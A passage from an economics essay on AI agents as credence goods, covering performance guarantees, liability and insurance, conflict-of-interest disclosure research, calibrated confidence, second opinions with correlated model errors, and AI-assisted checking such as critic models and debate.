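Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, still charges for usage but also offers a guarantee. *AI should earn its keep* (Wu, June 2026) explains how the company measures results. An AI estimator reviews each completed session, assesses whether the output was useful and estimates how many hours a human engineer would have needed to produce it. Cognition converts the hours into dollars at a standard rate. If the total for the year is less than the client's usage charges, Cognition makes up the difference in credits, up to $10 million.

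The client has some say in the result, because Cognition doesn't count code that she declines to merge into her program. She is unlikely to reject good code just to claim credits, since she would lose the code. But a client who can't judge the code may merge work with hidden faults. And if Devin writes a thousand lines when ten would have been enough, the estimator may count the hours an engineer would have needed to write all of them.

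Cognition checked the estimator against estimates from engineers at its clients, and Wu argues that errors in both directions average out over many tasks. That is true of random errors but not of a consistent bias. Suppose a client spends $1 million in a year and receives work worth $800,000. If the estimator values everything 50% too high, it reports $1.2 million and Cognition owes nothing. If it is accurate, Cognition owes $200,000 in credits, which the client can spend only on more work from the same agent.

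### Guarantees that leave out the hard cases

Several sellers of support agents also promise refunds. Their terms show how a seller can limit its risk by choosing which clients and cases count:

| Guarantee | When the seller pays | Main limits | What the client gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) | The client isn't satisfied | New clients, first 90 days, at least 250 paid conversations | Spending on Fin, up to $1 million |
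| Intercom's *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee* | Fin resolves less than 65% | Over 250,000 conversations a month | $1 million |
| Richpanel's *50% Resolution Guarantee* | The agent resolves less than half of eligible conversations | First 30 days | That period's subscription fees |

Another seller, Fini, sets a target of resolving 90% of eligible queries, which exclude fraud reviews, legal escalations and disputes over regulations. Suppose an agent resolves 95% of 800 easy queries and 20% of 200 hard ones. It resolves only 80% of the total but meets the 90% target if the contract excludes the hard queries. Excluding them can be reasonable, because a business may not want an agent to decide fraud cases at all. But the resolution rate is then weak evidence of how well the agent handles the queries where a mistake would do the most harm.

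Only the Fin satisfaction guarantee lets the client decide whether the work has failed, which avoids any argument over what counts as failure. It protects her well against an agent that annoys her customers in the first month, but it doesn't cover wrong answers that come to light after the 90 days.

### Who pays for a serious mistake

A 99-cent refund is little help to a business that loses an important customer because of a wrong answer. For larger losses, the client depends on the contract's liability terms. A clause on the limitations of outputs in Anthropic's published terms begins by placing a responsibility on the customer. In 2025, the standard business terms of Anthropic and OpenAI also limited the seller's liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Their indemnities (promises to cover a client's losses from certain claims) dealt mainly with claims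 that the service infringed copyright or other intellectual property. Large clients can negotiate different terms.

Under such a cap, a client who has paid $3,000 and loses $500,000 because of a faulty memo can recover at most 0.6% of her loss, even if she proves the seller was at fault. If the memo was her only purchase, the cap limits her to a refund of the price. In the standard market, such a refund deters undertreatment only if clients notice at least 80% of failures.

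A business's own insurance may cover the rest. Aon, an insurance broker, estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under policies that don't mention AI, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. A broad policy may cover an AI loss that it doesn't exclude, but the lack of explicit terms can also lead to disputed claims, as Rosanes reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026). RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a fragmented market in which some insurers exclude AI, some cover it explicitly or amend their policies, and others don't address it.

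Exclusions are becoming more common. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many policies contain it. Bloomberg Law calls the rollout limited so far, while Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, stresses how widely the exclusions have spread.

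General liability policies mostly cover injuries and property damage. For a faulty legal memo, the relevant policy is usually errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that AI exclusions were spreading through both types of policy.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes broad AI exclusions in insurance policies. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" in an interview covered by Saini (2026) in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. According to Hindustan Times, the firm has told insurers it will advise clients to look elsewhere if a policy excludes AI. Marsh negotiates for companies that buy insurance, so it has a commercial interest in wide coverage.

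Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which would be enough for most faulty memos but is far less than the largest losses that AI developers might cause. Bloomberg Law advises buyers to read the definitions closely. Some policies cover a model only if the buyer has declared it and uses it for the declared purpose, so she would need to check what happens when a seller replaces the model. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer can't explain, which could rule out most language models.

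Before setting a premium, these insurers often run simulations to estimate a model's error rate. Unlike Zendesk or Cognition, an insurer loses money if it underestimates the number of claims, so it has good reason to measure carefully. But it pays only when a client discovers a loss and makes a claim, so an agent whose mistakes nobody notices would be cheap to insure.

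## Whether disclosure protects clients

A guarantee compensates a client after the work has failed, whereas with disclosure the expert tells her something about himself before she relies on him. He may disclose a conflict of interest, such as a commission on what he recommends, or a limitation, such as how often he is wrong. She can then see which way a conflict may bias his advice but not how far, and she cannot work out from his error rate which cases he gets wrong.

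Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, and some consist of nothing else. In principle, a driver who learns that her mechanic earns more from coolers than from gaskets will discount his advice to buy a cooler. A mechanic who expects this has a reason to avoid the conflict.

### Advice that got worse after disclosure

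*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment that tested whether disclosure protects clients. In it, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students acted as advisers or clients. Clients saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned up to $5 for an accurate estimate of its value. Advisers examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more when the client was accurate. The rest earned more when the client guessed too high, and in one group, clients read this in a note in large type under the advice. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

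| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, hidden | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

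Disclosing the conflict raised the advice by $4.00, but the gap between the advice and the client's estimate widened by only about $2.50. Clients made larger errors and earned less, although the fall in earnings was not quite statistically significant.

People tended to underestimate how much money the jars held, so inflated advice often moved clients' guesses closer to the truth. The average jar held $18.16, and clients who knew of the conflict guessed almost exactly that on average. They did worse than clients who didn't know, because their individual guesses were further off.

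Cain's second experiment avoided this problem by using four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose it suggested $255,000. This time, clients who were told of the conflict discounted the advice significantly, which made them more accurate. But according to Loewenstein and colleagues, they still earned less than clients who were not told.

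An adviser may exaggerate more after disclosure because he expects the client to discount what he says. He may also feel that he owes her less because he has warned her, which psychologists call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Many of the advisers who changed their advice exaggerated more, but a smaller group toned it down because they feared the client would dismiss it. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger, since participants judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first.

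### Clients who follow advice they distrust

Even a client who recognizes that advice is biased may follow it. In the experiments in *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), an adviser met a client, who was a stranger, and recommended one of two dice lotteries. Almost everyone in a trial run preferred lottery A, but an adviser with a conflict of interest won something only if the client chose B. The table shows how many clients chose B when their adviser recommended it.

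| Experiment | Conflict hidden | Adviser disclosed it | Client's instructions disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small prizes | 53% | 81% | – |
| Larger prizes | 36% | 82% | – |
| Small prizes again | – | 84% | 52% |

Clients who heard about the conflict trusted the advice less, yet felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. "I get a prize only if you choose B" is a warning, but it also sounds like a request. Clients may also worry that refusing will look like an accusation. *Insinuation Anxiety*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found this worry whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory and whether the conflict was large or small. Both the pressure and the worry weakened when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict. Clients also resisted bad advice better when they could decide in private or change their minds later.

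The clients in these experiments could read both lists of prizes, so the experiments measure social pressure and not the difficulty of judging an expert. A patient who can't compare two treatments has even less basis for resisting that pressure. But she may find it easier to refuse advice from software than from a doctor sitting opposite her. The experiments didn't test this, because all the advisers were human.

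People can also take disclosure as a sign of expertise. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found that a blogger's disclosure could have this effect on readers and make the blogger more persuasive, though the effect weakened when readers stopped to think about it.

### Advisers who prefer to have nothing to declare

In all the experiments above, advisers could not avoid their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein let them refuse it in *Nothing to Declare* (2014). Advisers knew how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled, while clients saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for an estimate within 10 of the right number. In the paper's first experiment, every adviser gained if the client's estimate was high. In the second, advisers could choose to be paid $5 for an accurate estimate or $10 for one at least 100 too high.

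| | No choice, hidden | No choice, disclosed | Choice, hidden | Choice, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers with a conflict | 100% | 100% | 63% | 33% |
| Average advice, in dots above the truth | 29 | 92 | 62 | 8 |
| Clients who were close enough to earn $5 | 27% | 13% | 14% | 35% |

Disclosure hurt clients in the first experiment but helped them in the second because it led half of the advisers who would otherwise have accepted a conflict of interest to refuse it. Most of those who refused gave an ethical reason. Advisers who refused earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted.

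In a third experiment, some advisers could also decide whether to disclose. Of these, 23% accepted the conflict, compared with 39% when nobody could disclose and 16% when everybody had to. But the researchers told clients whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Outside the laboratory, a client may not notice that a disclosure is missing.

### What happened when doctors' payments became public

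American drug and device makers must report what they pay doctors, and the government publishes the payments in a register called Open Payments. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* followed 1,388 adults in a national survey. After the payments became public, people trusted their own doctors less, whether or not they knew that those doctors had taken any money. This loss of trust is poorly targeted because it also affects doctors who took no payments.

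Telling patients directly should work better. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with 1,903 patients whose doctors had each earned more than $20,000 from industry in the past year. Patients who received a written disclosure knew more about the conflicts. The trial also measured trust and attendance at appointments, but neither shows whether patients weighed recommendations any better. Many patients may not want to weigh recommendations more carefully. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of patients had little or no worry about researchers' ties to drug companies.

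The best evidence that disclosure changes medical practice comes from a 2009 Massachusetts law. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, compared doctors there with doctors in neighbouring states without one. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that prescriptions fell for statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics, the three kinds of drug they studied. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* examined the same law and found that doctors who had prescribed a lot of brand-name drugs accounted for most of the effect. Their prescribing changed before the state released any data, so patients reading about the payments can't have caused the change. Some doctors apparently changed their behaviour to avoid looking biased, much like the advisers who refused the conflict of interest in the dot experiment.

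Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2017) found in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* that heavier prescribers continued to receive high consulting and speaking fees after disclosure.

### When clients can use the information

Clients do sometimes respond well to a disclosed conflict of interest. In one of Cain and colleagues' experiments, clients gave biased advice less weight when they could compare it with unbiased advice. But this seemed to work only when they knew both advisers' interests, received both pieces of advice at once, and could see that one was clearly biased. Loewenstein and colleagues mention experiments in which disclosure worked better because clients could punish biased advisers or had many rounds of feedback, but neither is practical for a client who can't judge the advice.

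In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) are generally sceptical of the experiments in which disclosure worked. They argue that disclosure works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who is biased without knowing it gives no such sign. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar market in which advisers had reputations to protect, and they suggest that competition may make disclosure less necessary. They too warn that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse.

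### Commissions that the client knows about

Disclosure can also change what sellers pay advisers. Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani (2012) model this in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*. Suppose a client needs one of two products, and her adviser has an informed guess about which. A wrong recommendation damages his reputation, which he counts as a loss of 10. Without commissions, he recommends product A whenever it is more than 50% likely to suit her. If the maker of A pays him 3 more than the maker of B, he recommends A whenever the chance exceeds 35%.

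If the chance that product A suits a client is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, A suits 75% of the clients the adviser sends to it without the commission and 67.5% with it. A client who knows about the commission will therefore pay at most 67.50 for A instead of 75, which gives its maker a reason to cut the commission. When the commission is hidden, the maker can raise it without putting buyers off.

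But a cut doesn't always make people better off. If A costs 30 less to produce than B, then 35% is exactly the point above which recommending A creates more value overall, and an adviser who goes back to the 50% rule sends too many people to B. In *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012), Inderst and Ottaviani add that compulsory disclosure can protect naive clients, who would otherwise take the advice to be unbiased and overpay. This assumes that clients told about a commission know how much to discount the advice, but the clients in the coin-jar experiment did not.

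### Advertising in an assistant's answers

Sellers of AI assistants can choose whether to accept this kind of conflict. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users of its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. In the announcement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, it promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence the answers. A month later, in *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic ruled out ads in Claude and answers shaped by advertisers.

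A user can see from the label which words an advertiser paid for, but not whether the answer above the ad would have been different if nobody had advertised. She has to trust the promise that ads don't influence the answers. Researchers could ask the same questions on plans with and without ads and compare the answers, although they would miss any influence that affects both plans.

Clients who are told about a sales commission may still not know how much it affects the recommendations they receive. When OpenAI introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it disclosed that merchants would pay a fee on each purchase. It said product results were unsponsored, but that whether a merchant used the checkout was one of several factors in ranking merchants that sold the same item. A careful reader could learn from this which merchants the ranking might favour, but not by how much.

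An assistant without any ads or commissions can still be wrong, and disclosing a conflict does nothing about that.

### Why a general warning cannot find the wrong answer

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A warning that it can make mistakes applies equally to all 100 answers. If the client would get only 55 right on her own, she should still follow the agent every time, so the warning doesn't change what she should do. If she can afford to have a specialist check 50 answers, she has to pick them at random, and on average the specialist will find 10 of the 20 errors.

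Stating a confidence for each answer can help a great deal more, provided that it is calibrated. An agent is calibrated if, among all the answers it calls 62% likely to be right, 62% are right, and so on for every other figure. It might divide the same 100 answers like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| 62% | 50 | 31 | 19 |

By checking only the second group, the specialist finds 19 of the 20 errors for the same money.

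Calibrated confidence is useful to a client only if it is also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An agent that is right 80% of the time and says "80%" after every answer is perfectly calibrated, but no more useful than the general warning. An agent that says "98%" every time looks reassuring on any single question, and someone has to grade a large number of its answers to find out whether it is overconfident.

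### What people do with warnings and stated confidence

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson gave 400 people a language model's advice on logic questions and on estimating numbers from images. Some saw a disclaimer about relying on the model, some saw the uncertain parts of its answer highlighted, and some got a less explicit answer. These measures reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at relying on the model when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. Given the arithmetic above, this is the expected result for a general disclaimer.

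Expressing doubt about a particular answer helped more in an experiment by Sunnie Kim and others (2024), *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. The experiment had 404 participants answer medical questions, and most of these participants had help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still followed some of the wrong answers.

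A client also needs another source of knowledge when the agent is unsure. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that showing a model's confidence helped people trust it in the right cases, but didn't by itself improve their decisions. They suggest that people also need knowledge the model lacks. A lay client who reads that a legal memo is 62% likely to be right learns that she needs a lawyer, but she still doesn't know the law.

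### Published accuracy and the market for lemons

A seller can also publish how accurate its system is overall. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people use such figures when some of the systems are lemons, meaning bad products that look like good ones. Their 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems.

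Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons only 15%. Some participants could see each system's test accuracy, which was high for every good system and a third of the lemons. The chances below follow from that design.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a randomly chosen system is right | Chance that one with a high published accuracy is right | Extra right answers per ten decisions when people saw the figures |
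|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Publishing the systems' accuracy helped people choose better ones, but it did not significantly change how often they delegated a decision. When nine of the systems were lemons, even one with a high published accuracy was usually wrong, and people still delegated too often.

One group faced nine lemons and one good system, but a second figure, showing the quality of each system's data, let them identify the good one with certainty. They delegated only 58% of their decisions to AI, although most would have done better by delegating every time. People therefore used AI too little even when they could be sure it was good, despite using it too much when it was mostly bad.

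The design probably makes disclosure look more effective than it would be for clients of a credence good, because participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, and such clients seldom do. Even with this feedback, their beliefs about how many systems were lemons hardly improved over 30 rounds. The lemons were also unrealistically bad. Anyone who knew that a system was right 15% of the time on a yes-or-no question could be right 85% of the time by doing the opposite of what it recommended.

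### When few clients understand the certificate

The sellers in that experiment paid nothing for the figures. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines whether a firm would pay to prove its quality if only some users can understand the proof. In the paper's model, two firms each choose between a reliable AI model and a cheaper, less reliable one, and a firm with the reliable model can buy an accurate certificate of its reliability.

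Suppose there are 1,000 users, each willing to pay $5 more for a model they know to be reliable. The reliable model costs $2 more per user to run, and the certificate costs $1,000. If everyone understands the certificate, the firm gains $3 per user, or $2,000 in total after paying for the certificate. If only 200 do, it would gain $600 from them and lose $400 overall, so it sells the cheaper model, as does its rival. The certificate pays for itself only if more than a third of users understand it.

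The preprint calls this a quality trap because both firms sell the worse model, even though people would be better off if one of them sold the better one. Its three remedies are a standardized certificate, which lets more users recognize and reward quality; liability, which makes the unreliable model more expensive to sell; and a minimum standard, which acts directly but bluntly. The minimum standard is the only one that doesn't depend on users understanding a certificate or noticing when an answer has harmed them.

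## Second opinions and independent checks

A certificate can show a client how often an AI system is right, but not whether it is right about her problem. To check that, she can get a second opinion. It may expose a lie or a mistake, and an expert who knows she might seek one may decide not to lie. How well a second opinion protects her depends on what it costs and on whether the second expert tends to be wrong in the same cases as the first.

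### How the chance of a second opinion restrains an expert

Wolinsky (1993) argues in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* that clients' search for other opinions and experts' concern for their reputation can each discipline experts. Search is more likely to do so when another visit is cheap, and reputation when another visit is expensive.

An example with invented prices shows how search works. The market is the standard one with both verifiability and liability, so overtreatment is the only harm left. Experts charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the costly one, for profits of 1 and 2 respectively. Half the clients have the minor problem. A client who is told she needs the costly treatment can accept, or pay 0.50 to visit one more expert and follow his advice. No expert can tell whether he is her first or her second.

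An expert who recommends the costly treatment for a minor problem doubles his profit if the client accepts and loses all of it if she leaves, so he gains nothing by lying if half of these clients leave. But clients will leave only if another opinion is worth 0.50 to them, which it is when experts lie to about 13% of clients with minor problems. At that rate, about 11% of the clients who are told they need the costly treatment have a minor problem. The next expert would tell 87% of these the truth, which would save each of them 5.

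The threat of a second opinion therefore limits lying without ending it. If no expert lied, no client would pay for another visit, and lying would become profitable again. The same calculation also balances when experts lie to 77% of clients with minor problems, since a second opinion is again worth only 0.50 when the next expert would probably lie too. If a visit costs more than about 0.86, a second opinion is never worth paying for, and experts can lie to everyone.

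Pesendorfer and Wolinsky found that experts can become careless when clients shop around. Suppose a proper inspection costs an expert 0.50 and raises his chance of getting the job from 30% to 60%, because other experts are less likely to contradict him. He inspects only if the job earns him more than 1.67. If competition lowers his earnings from the job to 1, he is better off guessing, and the client can end up with several cheap opinions that are all poor.

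### What clients gained in experiments

Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016) tested the idea in the laboratory in *Second opinions in markets for expert services* and found that letting clients pay for a second opinion significantly reduced overtreatment. When second opinions were cheaper, clients got more of them, but overtreatment did not fall any further. The example above instead predicts that halving the cost of a visit to 0.25 should cut the rate of lying from 13% to 6%. Second opinions made the market more efficient only when they were cheap, because at the higher price clients' spending on search used up the savings.

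The evidence from real shops is less encouraging. In Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020), *On the value of second opinions*, undercover customers took computers with broken memory modules to 103 German repair shops. Some customers said another shop had already looked at the computer. Two shops repaired only software, which left 101.

| What the customer said about another shop | Computers repaired | Average price of a successful repair |
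|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 of 33 | €189 |
| It had found a hardware problem | 23 of 34 | €212 |
| It had found a hardware problem that nobody could repair | 27 of 34 | €242 |

The repair rates did not differ significantly. Prices were significantly higher when the customer passed on the wrong diagnosis, but not when she passed on the correct one. Bindra and colleagues suggest that a shop may expect a customer on her second visit to accept whatever it says. In the example above, experts hold back because they can't tell which visit it is, but these customers told the shop it was their second. A customer who repeats a wrong diagnosis may also sound like someone who knows little about computers.

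The study tests only the effect of mentioning an earlier opinion. A customer who compared two diagnoses without mentioning the first might still have benefited. The Zurich dentists, who heard that an online opinion was coming, didn't change their recommendations much either.

Clients may also do better not to tell experts how serious they suspect their problem is. In a laboratory experiment by Schneider, Meub and Bizer, clients received an imperfect hint about how serious their problem was. The hints led to more appropriate treatment overall, but when experts could see the hints, they more often cheated clients who seemed likely to have a serious problem.

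Search protects clients less against undertreatment, which Wolinsky's model rules out. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) studies a dishonest mechanic who replaces some wiring when he knows the engine needs an overhaul. The driver readily accepts the cheap repair. When the car breaks down again, she goes back to him because that is less trouble than finding someone new, and he sells her the overhaul as well. In the paper's model, clients do better when experts can see earlier diagnoses. The German shops charged more when they heard about an earlier diagnosis, but the main version of the model leaves out that response because it holds prices fixed.

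In Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, a client can be worse off when there are more experts to consult, when more of them are trustworthy, or when each consultation costs less. This happens because a biased expert imitates an honest one so that the client will stop seeking other opinions.

### Why free checking can leave the client with nothing

A client can also check a recommendation herself, for instance by describing her symptoms to a chatbot. Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, asks who gains when such checks become cheaper. His model has only one expert, who always knows the client's problem. The client decides how thorough a check to buy after she hears the recommendation.

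The figures below use the values in his numerical example, where a quarter of clients have the major problem. Solving it is worth 5 and costs the expert 4, while solving the minor problem is worth 3 and costs 1.

| Cost of checking | Price for minor / major | What happens | Expert's average profit | Client's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 3 / 5 | Expert is honest and treats everyone | 1.75 | 0 |
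| Moderate | 3 / about 4.82 | Expert sometimes lies, client sometimes catches him | In between | Less than 0.05 |
| Prohibitive | 3 / 5 | Expert is honest, client still refuses half of the costly treatments | 1.625 | 0 |

When checking is impossible, the client has to refuse some honest recommendations, because otherwise the expert would call every problem major. When checking is free, she can confirm that he is honest, so he can charge her everything the treatment is worth. At a moderate cost, she won't check unless the price leaves her something to gain, so he has to lower it. He also has to lie occasionally, since she wouldn't pay to check an expert who never lied.

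Kim concludes that AI tools help clients by moving them from the bottom row to the middle one, and that free checking would remove this benefit. But the benefit is small in his example. The client saves 0.18 on a treatment that a quarter of clients need, so the average saving is at most 0.045, under 3% of the value the market creates. The result for free checking also depends on the expert having no rivals. If clients could check everything for free and choose among several experts, competition would probably push prices down.

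### Separating diagnosis from treatment

The best evidence that hiring separate experts for diagnosis and treatment reduces unnecessary work comes from countries that stopped doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe.

In 2000, South Korea stopped doctors from profiting from the sale of drugs they prescribed. Sylvia Park and others (2005) found that the share of patients with viral illnesses who received antibiotics then fell from 80.8% to 72.8%, while the share for bacterial illnesses fell only from 91.6% to 89.7%. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, so doctors cut mainly useless prescriptions. But they still prescribed antibiotics to nearly three-quarters of patients with viral illnesses, even though they no longer profited from selling them, so habit, patients' expectations or mistaken beliefs must explain much of the overuse.

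Taiwan's reform let a clinic keep dispensing drugs if it employed a pharmacist. Yiing-Jenq Chou and others (2003) found that drug spending per visit fell by 12% to 36% at clinics without a pharmacist on site, but not at clinics with one. Total health spending did not fall. In Switzerland, where the rules differ by region, Boris Kaiser and Christian Schmid (2016) estimated that doctors who are allowed to sell drugs spend about 34% more on them per patient.

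Separating diagnosis from repair should cost less with AI agents than in car repair, because a second agent can read the same program or contract for little more than the price of the tokens. A client could pay one seller's agent to find faults and another seller's agent to repair them, and exclude the first seller from the repair work. Neither seller would then profit from inventing faults, but both agents could still miss the same fault.

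### Two experts who make the same mistakes

Suppose two honest experts are each wrong 20% of the time about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a contract clause would hold up in court. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If each is wrong with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

At a correlation of 0.6, this is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6%.

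| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Share of the first expert's errors that the second contradicts | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 80% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 22.4% | 56% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 12.8% | 32% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The client sees only the third column, and it can mislead her. Experts with correlated errors agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. When two equally good experts disagree, she still doesn't know which one is right. If she picks one at random whenever they disagree, she is right 80% of the time overall, the same as if she had asked only one. The second opinion helps her because disagreement shows which cases need a third.

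Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and others, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying a better checker may therefore reduce the number of errors but raise the share made by both the checker and the model it checks.

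The 60% measures how often a client who compares two wrong answers would see no warning. It isn't the *ρ* in the formula, because it leaves out cases where only one model is wrong.

Shared errors also affect models that grade other models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and others, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A second model is still worth asking. Even asking the same model twice helped in Kalai and colleagues' test, because a model that is guessing often gives a different answer the next time, though this works less well on mistakes the model makes consistently.

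Honest errors can also hide fraud. Baumann and Rasch find that when experts get better at recognizing minor problems, dishonest ones may recommend more unnecessary major treatments, while clients seek as many second opinions as before. This may be because, as in the earlier example, clients pay for another visit only if the first recommendation is wrong often enough, so when honest errors become rarer, dishonest experts can lie more often without prompting more second opinions. An early version of Wolinsky's *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* adds that when experts can misdiagnose, each client's search harms other clients and tends to raise prices.

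### Work that comes with its own check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 89 × 97 works. If a client can get an expert to deliver work she can check this easily, she doesn't need a second opinion or much trust in the expert.

Tests can provide an independent check on a program if the agent didn't write them. An agent that has misunderstood the task will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its tests, which will then miss the resulting errors. It is better for the client to write the tests before the work starts and keep them where the agent can't access them.

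A client who delegates a legal memo can require an exact quotation and a page number for every claim. If the memo cites 40 cases and each takes three minutes to look up, she can check all of them in two hours. She still won't learn which cases are missing. A record of the agent's searches would help a specialist judge that, but it wouldn't help a lay client.

Mathematics offers the most complete check. A mathematician or an AI model can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small, well-tested program checks every step. The outcome of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. Readers can miss errors in a proof written only in ordinary prose.

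A Lean proof shows that a statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement is the one people wanted proved. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof, because no such numbers exist. In a long statement full of technical definitions, a mistake that makes it trivial can be hard to notice. Lean's conventions can also mislead a reader. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers.

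Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. A specialist may be able to do that in an hour, even when the proof itself would have taken weeks to check. A client who doesn't understand the mathematics still has to trust the specialist. Most delegated work can't be checked this way, because nobody can state formally what makes a diagnosis or a marketing plan good.

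### AI help for a judge who knows less

A client who can't evaluate an answer may be able to evaluate an objection to it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and others at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code. On code with naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred the model's criticisms to human-written ones 63% of the time, and the model caught more bugs than paid reviewers. It also invented bugs, which could lead a person to reject sound work. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

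In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. Akbir Khan and others (2024) tested this on questions about stories that only the debaters could read.

| Judge | Correct without help | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker language model | 48% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 88% |

Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so the debates helped a great deal, but the human judges still chose the wrong answer in 12% of cases. The debaters could also quote the story, and the judges could see whether each quotation was genuine, whereas a patient who listens to two models argue about an x-ray has no text to check their claims against.

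Zachary Kenton and others (2024) tested debates on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. Judges with a debate also did better than judges who answered the questions themselves when the debaters had read something the judges hadn't, but the results were mixed on other tasks, including mathematics and programming. The format also matters. Alicia Parrish and others (2022) found that people did no better on hard reading questions after seeing a single written argument for each side.

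These experiments used models that are now at least two years old. Stronger debaters may find better objections, but they may also defend wrong answers more convincingly. And if both debaters share a blind spot, neither will point out the errors that fall within it.

### What checking costs

Suppose a firm has 100 memos from an AI agent that is wrong 20% of the time, and each error the firm misses costs it $5,000. A specialist who is always right charges $500 per memo. The firm can have her read every memo, or it can run a second AI model over them for next to nothing and send her only the ones where the models disagree.

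| Check | Memos the specialist reads | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | $100,000 |
| Specialist reads everything | 100 | 0 | $50,000 |
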